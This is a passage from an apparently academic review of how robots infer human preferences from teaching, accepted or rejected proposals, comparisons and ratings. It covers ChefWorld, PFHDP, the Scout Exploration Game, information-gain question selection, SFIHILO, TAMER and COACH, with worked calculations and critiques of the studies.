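| Simulated person | Literal robot, person not teaching | Pragmatic robot, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the two columns differ in both the person and the robot, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the robot's interpretation. The simulated people also behaved exactly as the robot expected. The person and the robot still need to share a convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue button to ask for a red object, which works only if the robot interprets blue as red.

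In some cases a literal robot can't be corrected at all. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of only 0.2 that the person wants a sandwich. Seeing bread raises this to 0.33, so the robot still adds tomatoes and makes soup. If the person adds tomatoes instead, the robot adds bread and makes soup anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a block-building task with the same structure. They show that, however rational the robot assumes the person to be, its belief after the first action can't exceed

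$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

where b is its starting belief in the less flexible goal. When b is below one third, the result is below one half, so the person can't stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

They start with a literal robot, work out how a person would teach it, and then have the real robot expect that teaching. One round of this reasoning is enough if every goal has its own signalling actions and those actions don't reduce the person's reward. The sandwich example meets both conditions, but the paperclip example doesn't, because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up a little reward to send the right signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in calculations, and they leave games in which several goals share the same best signal to future work.

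### When the person misjudges the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can work out what the robot believes, with any errors showing up as noise in the person's choices. But people can be systematically wrong about this. Somebody who thinks the robot has already understood may stop teaching too soon. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, address this with a method called PFHDP, short for particle filter-based hierarchical dynamic programming. It tracks the robot's belief, b_R, and also b_H(b_R), the person's estimate of that belief. The modelled person acts on the estimate:

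$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s,b_H(b_R),a_R,\theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,b_H(b_R),a_H,a_R;\theta)}$$

The person can't see the robot's belief but can see what the robot does. PFHDP therefore represents the person's estimate with 100 "particles", each a guess at the robot's whole belief, and revises them after every round:

1. It updates each particle as the robot would have updated that belief after the latest pair of actions.
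2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that a robot with that belief would have done what the robot just did.
3. It draws a new set of 100, which copies the heavier particles and drops many of the lighter ones.

For example, if the robot reaches for tomatoes, particles in which it was sure of a sandwich lose weight.

The robot updates its own belief with

$$b_R'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s,b_R,a_R,\theta)\,b_R(\theta)$$

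The person acted on b_H(b_R), but the robot doesn't know that estimate, so Li, Shi and colleagues use b_R in this formula instead, reasoning that the two should eventually agree. Until then, the robot interprets each action as though the person knew exactly what it believed, which is the assumption that PFHDP was meant to remove.

The first of their two test worlds was a version of ChefWorld with up to ten recipes and six ingredients. The second was GridWorld, where the person and the robot move around a grid and the person likes some marked points and dislikes others. They compared PFHDP with three other methods:

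- ECIRL, the algorithm of Malik and colleagues with a perfectly rational person.
- ECIRL-R, which allows for mistakes but not for the person's estimate of the robot's belief.
- oDec-AIRL, which learns from several agents at once and has no explicit model of the person.

In ChefWorld, PFHDP gave the robot the strongest belief in the true recipe and earned the most reward in the two larger versions. In GridWorld, its estimates were closest to the person's true preferences, although every method's estimates fluctuated more there.

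The methods weren't tested on equal terms. All the people were simulated, and they made noisy choices of the kind that PFHDP assumes and ECIRL doesn't. The simulated person also took the robot's actions into account only if the method calculated the value of joint actions. Some of the gap may therefore come from certain robots having more helpful partners.

Li, Shi and colleagues then varied β in ChefWorld over 500 steps. The robot started with equal belief in every recipe, and the person started with a random estimate of that belief. The two reached agreement at about step 80 with β = 10, step 140 with β = 5 and step 260 with β = 1. With β = 0.5, the person's choices were so random that the two never reached stable agreement. Even 80 steps is a lot to ask of a user.

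A person and a robot can also agree about what the robot believes when that belief is wrong. For example, they can agree that the robot expects salad while the person wants soup. In the experiment, β = 10 produced the fastest agreement, but β = 5 left the robot with a stronger belief in the true recipe. The paper suggests that highly rational people produce fewer teaching actions. This is hard to reconcile with Fisac and colleagues' ChefWorld results, where success kept rising with rationality up to 100%. The difference may come from PFHDP's approximations, and it may also be partly chance, since each result is an average of ten runs.

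Evidence from real people is scarcer, but Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, tested a learner that models what its teacher thinks it knows. They analysed data from 30 people who taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards. When the agent detected that the teacher was wrong about what it knew, it told them which possibility remained open, for example that the rule might still concern the cards' fill instead of their shape. Teachers chose significantly more informative cards with this agent than with one that had no model of them. The task involved sorting rules instead of values, but unlike PFHDP's robot, the agent could correct the person's mistake by speaking.

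### When the person isn't teaching

People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants only had to do the task, while others were told that another person would learn from watching them. The second group often walked back and forth over safe tiles, revisiting 1.38 tiles on average compared with 0.10 in the first group. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the values of the tiles more accurately from the second group's routes, even though it doesn't account for teaching. However, the participants believed they were teaching a person, and might teach a robot differently.

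A robot that expects teaching can go wrong when there isn't any. In the meal example, suppose the person wants a sandwich one time in five, and the robot knows this. A teaching person who wants soup always adds tomatoes, and a person who isn't teaching picks at random. The team then makes the right dish this often:

| Robot | Person | Right dish |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Teaching | 100% |
| Literal | Teaching | 80% |
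| Literal | Not teaching | 80% |
| Pragmatic | Not teaching | 60% |

The pragmatic robot does worst with the person who isn't teaching, because it interprets every portion of bread as a request for a sandwich, but half the people who want soup add bread without intending it as a signal.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that no game with a shared reward can reverse this order, though some pairs may tie. The proof has three steps. With a teaching person, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to teaching. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as one who isn't teaching, because the person designs the teaching for that robot. With a person who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that person. A robot that wrongly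 expects teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects none.

They then tested both robots on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot inferred the tiles' values less accurately from people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did from people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

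One reason is that people don't teach consistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants asked to teach. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, find that teachers sometimes plan and sometimes use simple rules to save mental effort. Yet when Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of participants, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still above the literal robot's, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

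Giving the robot a more accurate model of people, one that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour, didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about their values. Inferring values depends on how much more likely an action is under one set of values than under another, and a model can get that ratio wrong while predicting most actions well.

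Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is easier to control even if its model of the person is wrong. The meal example supports both sides. With people who don't teach, the literal robot makes the right dish more often, but it never makes a sandwich for someone who wants one. The pragmatic robot always does, but it makes more mistakes with soup. Average accuracy matters most if a wrong sandwich is merely annoying, but if the unlikely request is "stop", it matters more that the person can make that request successfully.

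Simulations by Malik and colleagues suggest that the person's behaviour matters more than the robot's expectations. Teams made the right dish over 90% of the time when the simulated person taught, about 70% when the person was rational but didn't teach, and about 40% when the person was noisy and didn't teach. Expecting teaching made little difference with the rational non-teacher. With the noisy one, robots that expected teaching succeeded 36% to 41% of the time, compared with 48% for a robot with the right model of the person.

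In a pilot study by the same researchers, 12 people worked with both kinds of robot on a virtual cooking task. The robot that expected teaching was significantly more successful only in the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred that robot. But the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the study provides little evidence about people who don't know.

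It may be easier to train people to teach than to perfect the robot's model of them. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), 20 novices demonstrated tasks to a robot, some after augmented-reality training. Robots that learned from the trained group had a success rate 63 percentage points higher at moving blocks, and the trained group kept an advantage on new tasks two months later. These robots learned from stored demonstrations, so it is still unclear whether such training would also improve the pushes and choices people make while a robot is working.

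## Learning from accepted and rejected proposals: the Scout Exploration Game

People can't always act directly on a robot's task, as they do when they push its arm or add an ingredient to a meal. When robots search dangerous ground, for example, a person may have to supervise from a distance, able to answer questions but not to touch anything. Yuan and colleagues built the Scout Exploration Game to study this situation. The human commander can only accept or reject the paths that three robot scouts propose, and the scouts have to infer the commander's priorities from those answers.

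A yes or no carries much less information than a push, which has a direction and a strength. To learn more from each answer, the scouts consider why the commander chose it over the alternative, as the pragmatic robot in ChefWorld did. They can also explain their proposals in the hope of getting better answers.

### The mission

The scouts start in the bottom right corner of a map of 20 by 20 tiles and need to find a safe path to the top left. They can't see what a tile holds until one of them comes close. They have four goals (time, suspicious devices, exploration and resources), and only the commander sees how much weight each goal carries. The goals compete, because every detour to pick up a gold brick takes time.

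The scouts share one estimate of the weights and plan jointly, but each proposes its own path. After the commander answers, scouts whose paths were accepted follow them as far as the terrain allows, while those whose paths were rejected replan using the updated estimate.

Three yes-or-no answers make eight possible replies in each round, but the scouts' planning problem is far larger. Yuan and colleagues estimate the size of its game tree, which contains every way the game could unfold, at 10¹²⁶, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. The scouts therefore build a smaller set of candidate plans, T, and choose the best one.

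To score a plan τ, they predict how far the team will have achieved each goal by the end of the game. These four numbers are the plan's features, Φ(τ). Hidden tiles make the prediction uncertain, so the scouts simulate the plan on several maps that fit what they have seen so far and average the results. They then choose

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau \in T}\; \bar\theta \cdot \bar\Phi(\tau)$$

where Φ̄ is the average of the simulated features and θ̄ is the average of the scouts' belief about the weights. The coffee arm kept a single estimate of the weights to save time. For the scouts, this simplification costs nothing when they compare plans, because a plan's score is a weighted sum and its expected value depends only on the average weights. But a single estimate doesn't show how sure the scouts are.

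### Why the scouts propose the plan they think best

Yuan and colleagues decided against having the scouts choose proposals by expected information gain, although many learning systems choose their questions this way. The scouts could learn quickly by proposing the paths for which they could least predict the commander's answer, but a proposal also gives the commander information about the scouts. Proposing a path because they are unsure about it makes the scouts look unreliable and hides what they currently believe.

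The scouts instead propose the plan that is best under their current estimate. If all three paths ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see that the scouts have the wrong priorities and correct them by rejecting the paths.

However, scouts that propose paths they expect the commander to like will often get the answer they expected and learn little from it. An error in their weights can also go unnoticed if it doesn't change which plan ranks best. The argument for proposing the best plan is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, since the scouts chose their proposals in the same way for every participant.

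### The first-level update

The scouts begin by taking each answer at face value. If the commander accepts a path, a plan that includes it probably serves the commander's weights better than a plan without it. For scout i, let Φ(τᵢ) stand for the features of the candidate plans that include its path, and Φ(¬τᵢ) for the features of those that don't. Applied to these two options, the noisy-choice model gives

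$$P_i = P(\text{accept path } i \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\neg\tau_i)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta_i}}$$

Here Δᵢ = Φ(τᵢ) − Φ(¬τᵢ) is the difference that the path makes to the four goals. A path that makes no difference to the total score has a 50% chance of acceptance. (The published formula adds up the features of the plans on each side instead of averaging them, so Δᵢ also depends on how many candidate plans happen to include the path.)

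The scouts want weights that make the commander's answers as probable as possible, so they take the logarithm of the probability and find the direction in which it rises fastest. For an acceptance, the logarithm is

$$\ln P_i = -\ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta_i}\right)$$

and its derivative with respect to θ is β(1 − Pᵢ)Δᵢ. A rejection has probability 1 − Pᵢ, and the derivative of its logarithm is −βPᵢΔᵢ. If mᵢ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, a single expression covers both cases. Adding it up over the three scouts gives the update:

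$$g(m) = \beta\sum_{i=1}^{3}(m_i - P_i)\,\Delta_i \qquad\qquad \bar\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta + \eta\, g(m)$$

The scouts calculate Pᵢ using their current estimate θ̄, and the step size η sets how far the estimate moves. They then replace the updated estimate with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to 1.

The coffee arm also adjusted its weights along a difference in features, but the size of the update didn't depend on whether it had predicted the push. The scouts multiply each difference by mᵢ − Pᵢ, so they make a larger update when an answer is further from their prediction.

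### One acceptance, worked by hand

Suppose the scouts start with a weight of 0.25 on each goal, and consider the answer to just one proposal, a path that leads to a suspicious device. Compared with plans that leave it out, the path changes the scores for time, devices, exploration and resources by

$$\Delta = (-0.4,\; 0.8,\; 0.2,\; -0.2)$$

With β = 1 and a step size of 0.2, the scouts value the path at 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which gives it a 52.5% chance of acceptance. The commander accepts it. The scouts add 0.2 × 0.475 × Δ to their weights and get (0.212, 0.326, 0.269, 0.231). These add up to 1.038, so the scouts subtract 0.0095 from each:

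| | Time | Devices | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After an acceptance | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| After a rejection | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The weight on devices rises most, as it should. The weight on exploration also rises, although the commander may have accepted the path only because of the device. This resembles the unintended learning of the coffee arm. The commander accepts or rejects a path as a whole, so the scouts need to propose several paths with different combinations of benefits before they can tell which goal the commander had in mind.

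Under the same formula, a drawback of proposing the plan that seems best is that scouts who are confident of acceptance learn much less from an acceptance than from a rejection. If they had been 90% sure that the commander would accept this path, an acceptance would have moved the weights only about a fifth as far, and a rejection would have moved them 1.7 times as far.

The update also assumes that the commander judges each path separately. Two scouts might propose to investigate the same device, and the commander might reject one proposal only because one visit is enough. The scouts would count that rejection as evidence that devices matter less.

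### The second-level update

A commander who knows that the scouts are learning may choose answers partly to teach them, which is the pedagogic behaviour described in the previous section. Suppose the commander's true weights are 0.40 for time, 0.25 for devices, 0.15 for exploration and 0.20 for resources. The path to the device is then worth 0.03, a slight gain, so the commander would lean towards accepting it if nothing else mattered.

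But the scouts value the path at 0.10, which is too high. If the commander accepts it, the scouts will put even less weight on time, which they already undervalue. Their weights start at a distance of 0.19 from the true ones. An acceptance increases the distance to 0.24, and a rejection reduces it to 0.17. A commander who wants to teach the scouts may therefore reject a path despite mildly liking it.

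To allow for this, the scouts use a second probability. It covers the whole reply m, meaning the three answers together:

$$Q(m \mid \bar\theta;\theta) = \frac{e^{-\beta_2\lVert \bar\theta + \eta g(m) - \theta\rVert^2}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\beta_2\lVert \bar\theta + \eta g(m') - \theta\rVert^2}}$$

The expression θ̄ + ηg(m) is the estimate that the first-level update would produce after reply m. The commander is more likely to choose m if this estimate is close to the true weights θ. The sum runs over all eight possible replies, and β₂ sets how reliably the commander chooses the more instructive ones.

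A good explanation of the reply should make it both a reasonable judgement of the paths and a useful lesson. Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*, therefore multiplies the two probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the scouts can calculate the two derivatives separately and add them. For Q, the derivative with respect to θ is

$$2\beta_2\left(\bar\theta + \eta g(m) - \theta\right) - 2\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_{m'\sim Q}\left[\bar\theta + \eta g(m') - \theta\right]$$

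where 𝔼 is the average over the eight replies, each weighted by its probability under Q. Both θ̄ and θ cancel, which leaves 2β₂η(g(m) − 𝔼[g(m′)]). With the step size included, the full update is

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta + \eta g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\left(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_{m'\sim Q}\left[g(m')\right]\right)$$

The last term compares the commander's reply with the replies the commander could have given. The idea comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in which a teacher picks one example from a small batch and the learner compares it with the examples the teacher didn't pick. The scouts can make this comparison easily because there are only eight possible replies.

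The scouts need the true weights to calculate Q, but they are still learning those weights, so they use the result of the first-level update, θ̄ + ηg(m), instead.

In the worked example, with β₂ = 1, this substitution gives the alternative reply, a rejection, a probability of 49%. The extra term adds about 0.039Δ to the 0.095Δ of the first-level update, and the new weights are roughly (0.18, 0.34, 0.26, 0.21). With a single proposal, the second-level update only moves the weights about 40% further in the same direction. With three proposals, it can change how much each answer counts relative to the others. It can't reverse an answer's effect, because the multiplier on Δᵢ is always mᵢ minus a probability, so an acceptance always counts in favour of the path.

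This extra step helps only if the commander is really teaching. If the commander in the example had accepted the path because it was slightly worthwhile, the second-level update would have moved the weights further from their true values. Milli and Dragan found the same risk with robots that wrongly expect to be taught.

In principle, the scouts could then consider a commander who knows they reason this way, and so on without end. Yuan and colleagues stop at a commander who understands the first-level update, on the grounds that people can manage that much reasoning about another mind.

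### Does reasoning about the teacher help?

We can't answer this question from the game because all the scouts in the experiment used both updates. Yuan tested the idea with human teachers on a different task. Twenty university students taught a virtual learner which tiles on a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. In each round, the computer drew an arrow on each of ten random tiles, and the student picked the arrow that would give the learner the most helpful advice about where to go.

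Each student taught two learners. One learned only from the chosen arrow, while the teacher-aware learner also compared it with the other nine. On all five maps, the teacher-aware learner finished significantly closer to the true values of the tiles. It did worse with the students than with a computer teacher that matched its model of a teacher exactly. When the computer picked arrows at random, the learner treated those choices as deliberate, and its advantage disappeared.

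The results suggest that people choose helpful examples and that a learner can benefit from expecting them to. But the extra term also makes the learner's steps larger, as it did in the worked example. In Yuan's experiments with computer teachers, the step size was 0.001 and the coefficient on teaching was around 10,000, so the extra term had about 20 times the weight of the ordinary one. Some of the advantage may come from the larger steps, so a face-value learner with a larger step size would have been a fairer comparison.

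### Testing the scouts with people

To test the scouts, Yuan and colleagues recruited undergraduates from two Californian universities, who played in a web browser for course credit. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of seven sets of weights and placed them in one of three groups:

- The proposals-only group saw each path on the map with a plain description, such as which scout would follow which line.
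- The brief-explanation group also learned the main benefit of each path, for example that it was among the best 1% for saving time.
- The full-explanation group learned the costs as well, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' weights were changing.

The system adapted its explanations to the satisfaction scores participants gave after each round, and shortened messages it had already given. Every two rounds, participants estimated the scouts' current weights by moving four sliders. The scouts didn't use these estimates, so the researchers could measure how well people understood the scouts without affecting what the scouts learned.

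| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
| Rank correlation between the scouts' weights and the true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When people's understanding of the scouts levelled off | No improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |

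The scouts' estimates levelled off within the first 25% of the game. In all three groups, the estimates were significantly closer to the true ranking at the end than at the start, so the scouts learned something even from yes-or-no answers to unexplained paths. They learned significantly more in the two groups with explanations, but the difference between brief and full explanations (0.4 and 0.5) was not significant.

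### How much did the scouts learn?

The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of goals and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau_K = \frac{C - D}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Four goals make six pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means that 3.6 pairs are in the correct order on average, compared with three from guessing. A tau of 0.4 corresponds to 4.2 pairs and 0.5 to 4.5.

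By this measure, the scouts in the proposals-only group learned very little. Yuan and colleagues report that, a quarter of the way through the game, the scouts in every group had correctly ranked the importance of at least 60% of the goals. Ranking 60% of pairs of goals correctly is equivalent to a tau of 0.2, and guessing would get 50% right.

Ties complicate the translation into pairs. Two of the seven sets of weights had two equally important goals, and another valued everything except resources. Suppose the other three goals in this last set mattered equally. Only three of the six pairs, those that include resources, would then have a correct order. Scouts that ranked resources last would have learned all there was to learn about the ranking, but the formula above would give them a tau of only 0.5. A common correction for ties would raise it to 0.71. The highest possible tau may therefore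 have been below 1 in some games, which would make 0.5 a better result than it looks.

On the other hand, even a tau of 1 wouldn't show that the scouts had the right weights, because tau depends only on the order of the weights. Suppose the true weights are (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and the scouts estimate (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22). The order is correct, but a path that raises the score for time by 0.3 and lowers the score for devices by 0.5 is worth 0.135 to the commander, while the scouts value it at −0.046 and would avoid it.

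Yuan and colleagues describe the scouts' estimates as converging by 25% of the game. In a 16-round game, that is only four rounds, or a dozen yes-or-no answers. But with full explanations, the estimates levelled off at about 0.5, still short of the true ranking, and improved little over the roughly 36 answers that followed.

One possible reason is that once the scouts' estimate is good enough to produce paths that the commander will accept, they may keep proposing similar paths, and the remaining errors may never show. An occasional proposal designed to test the estimate might expose those errors, but it could also make the scouts appear less reliable.

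The choice of participants for the analysis also leaves some doubt about the exact figures. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, 19 failed attention checks during the game, leaving 148. The researchers then removed 13 outliers whose alignment scores were unusually high or low at some point in the game. Four were in the proposals-only group, two in the brief-explanation group and seven in the full-explanation group.

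Excluding inattentive people is standard, but excluding people for their results can change the quantity the study measures. If the full-explanation group's average is 0.5 and the seven people removed from it had all scored zero, including them would lower the average to 0.43, still well above that of the proposals-only group. Yuan and colleagues have made their data and code public, so other researchers can check how much the exclusions matter.

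### Why did explanations help?

The scouts in all three groups used the same learning rule and chose proposals the same way. They learned more in the groups with explanations, so participants in those groups must have given more informative answers.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people understand what the scouts currently believed, and so give better answers. Two of their results don't fit this very well. First, people with full explanations estimated the scouts' weights significantly better than people with brief ones throughout the second half of the game, but their scouts didn't learn significantly more. Second, the scouts in the two groups with explanations were already ahead after 25% of the game, but the groups' understanding of the scouts didn't differ significantly until 50%.

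A simpler possibility is that people learned from the explanations what the paths would do. A coloured line on a half-hidden map doesn't show clearly whether a path will save time or help with exploration. A commander who can't tell will answer almost at random, however well they know the weights. One sentence about the path's main benefit may be enough, which would explain why brief explanations helped the scouts about as much as full ones.

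Yuan and colleagues offer two other reasons why the additional detail didn't help the scouts. People may have been too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use it. Or, with only eight possible replies, they may have been able to find the best one without understanding the scouts very well. Full explanations also made each round longer, at about two minutes compared with less than a minute and a half in the other groups.

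The detail did help people understand the scouts, but this is partly to be expected because the full explanations included information about how the scouts' weights were changing. More strikingly, after about 15 rounds of watching the scouts make proposals and respond to the answers, participants in the proposals-only group were no better at estimating the scouts' weights than at the start. This counts against one reason for proposing the best plan, that such proposals would reveal what the scouts believed. At least in this game, people seem to have needed the explanations as well.

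Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so participants may have had little reason to distrust them, with or without explanations. Yuan and colleagues left the effect of better alignment on the team's performance to future work. Correcting the order of two goals may change the scouts' route greatly on one map and not at all on another.

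The participants also had an easier job than most real users would. The researchers assigned the weights and displayed them on screen throughout the game, so a commander could compare every path with four exact percentages. A person who wants a robot to be quick but careful has no such display and may not know how much speed they would give up for more care until the robot proposes something.

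## Learning from comparisons and ratings

People find it easier to weigh speed against care when they have concrete options to consider. A robot can show someone two trajectories, ask which is better and update its belief about θ from the answer. It can also let the person rate its behaviour as it acts. Both methods are easier for people than giving demonstrations, because someone who can't steer a seven-joint arm can usually tell whether it moved well.

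### What one choice reveals

If a person prefers trajectory ξ_A to ξ_B, the noisy-choice model and Bayes' rule give

$$P(\theta \mid A \succ B) \propto P(\theta)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_A)-\Phi(\xi_B))}}$$

When a person chooses A over B, the robot's belief shifts towards value weights that score A above B. In the coffee arm example, a hurried owner cares mostly about path length and scores the direct route 0.12 higher than the low route. A careful owner cares more about the mug's height and scores the low route 0.24 higher. With β = 10, a hurried owner would choose the low route 23% of the time and a careful one 92%. If the robot starts by giving each type of owner a probability of 0.5 and the owner picks the low route, the probability that the owner is careful rises to 0.80.

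### Choosing the next question

Some pairs of trajectories teach the robot much more than others. A popular method called volume removal picks the question that should rule out the most candidate weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows how this goes wrong with a robot that considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the person's favourite. The robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 because the answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

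They choose questions by expected information gain instead:

$$I = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here y is the answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. H(y) is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The other term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. This remaining uncertainty is high when the options are hard to tell apart. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the robot can't predict.

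With two equally likely hypotheses, the calculation looks like this:

| Probability of "yes" under each hypothesis | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score, because the score depends only on the average probability of each answer, which is 0.5 every time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself is an optimal question by that measure. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually returns a different question.

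The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. Each question has a penalty for burdens such as the person's time, and the robot stops when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits per question. After a "yes" to the 0.9 and 0.1 question, another equally clear question would gain 0.21 bits, so the robot asks it. After a second "yes", the next would gain only 0.03 bits, so the robot stops.

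Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people on a real Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. Participants ranked the features by importance, then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. In the simulations, they also preferred the trajectory optimised for the weights learned through information gain. The researchers skipped this comparison on the real robot because computing the trajectories would have taken too long, so the real-robot results show only that the questions were easier. The ranking was meant to keep participants' answers consistent, and it may have made them easier to learn from than ordinary users.

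Informative questions can't make up for a reward model that is too simple. A linear model, which scores behaviour by a weighted sum of features, can only favour more or less of a feature, never a value in the middle. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaced the sum with a Gaussian process, a more flexible model that can represent such a preference. In a user study, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of people's choices when it selected informative questions. It predicted 62% with random questions, the same as a linear model with informative ones.

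People can also indicate how strongly they prefer an option. In the user studies of *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), answers on a scale led to better predictions than plain choices did.

All this assumes that the robot asks questions only to gather information, unlike the scouts, whose proposals were also meant to show the commander what they believed.

### When the robot can't predict its own effects

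A robot that chooses questions by information gain has to know what each option would be like for the person. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which can't know this in advance. A user may care how tiring a walk is, but the same control settings can tire two people differently, so the robot has to try them on the user to find out.

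Their method, SFIHILO, learns two models at once. The forward model predicts outcomes from control settings, and the inverse model estimates how much the user values those outcomes. Each round has five steps:

1. The robot runs new control settings and measures the outcomes.
2. The user compares the trial with the previous one, so each new trial yields one comparison.
3. The robot refits the forward model, with more weight on recent trials if the user's body is still adapting to the device.
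4. It updates the inverse model, a Gaussian process over outcomes.
5. It chooses the settings for the next trial.

After the last trial, the robot picks the settings with the highest expected reward under both models.

Ordinary information gain can fail at step 5, because the robot may not manage to produce the outcomes it wants to ask about. Park and Collins propose a rule called Boundary Lookahead. The robot gathers a set of settings that the user might or might not prefer to the latest trial. It then imagines running a candidate u, imagines the outcome and the user's answer, and updates both models as if this had happened. The candidate's score is

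$$a(u) = U_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\text{after } u}\right]$$

where U is the average information that the robot could still gain by comparing the settings in that set with the latest trial. A candidate scores well if trying it would help settle many comparisons besides its own.

Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each, noisy measurements and bodies that gradually adapted. They counted the comparisons needed to predict 90% of a user's choices between new pairs of outcomes. Random trials took 958 comparisons, ordinary information gain 563 and Boundary Lookahead 413. At two minutes per trial, 413 comparisons would still take almost 14 hours. About 50 comparisons were enough on an easier test that left out pairs the user valued almost equally, and for many users the finer distinctions may not be worth another 12 hours of trials.

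When the robot could use any settings, Boundary Lookahead's final choice was about as good as ordinary information gain's. Boundary Lookahead did better when the researchers restricted four of the eight control parameters, as a new device or safety rule might, and had the robot choose again using what it had learned. Leaving out an outcome the user cared about did much more damage than including an irrelevant one, which is why some robots ask about missing features.

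Park and Collins have not yet tested SFIHILO on people. The simulated users had fixed values and never got tired of answering, though their bodies changed.

### Ratings during action

A comparison doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. As Poole and Lee (2026) point out in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, the preferred option may be the less bad of two bad ones. With a rating, a person judges one behaviour on its own as "good" or "bad", and can do so while the robot is acting, but it is difficult to decide what the rating measures.

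Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, treat it as a judgement to predict. The robot learns a function Ĥ(s, a), its estimate of the rating that the person would give to action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In its simplest form, the update after a rating h is

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \eta\left(h - \hat H(s,a)\right)$$

where η is the step size. With human trainers, a program using TAMER learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned alone.

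TAMER assumes that people's rating of an action doesn't depend on how the robot usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden tiles. For two attempts, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. On the third attempt, it behaved acceptably for every group. Participants rated its first step, which was identical across groups, from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 from people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it behave acceptably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well.

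Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats a rating as a comment on how an action compares with the robot's current behaviour. The formal name for this quantity is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

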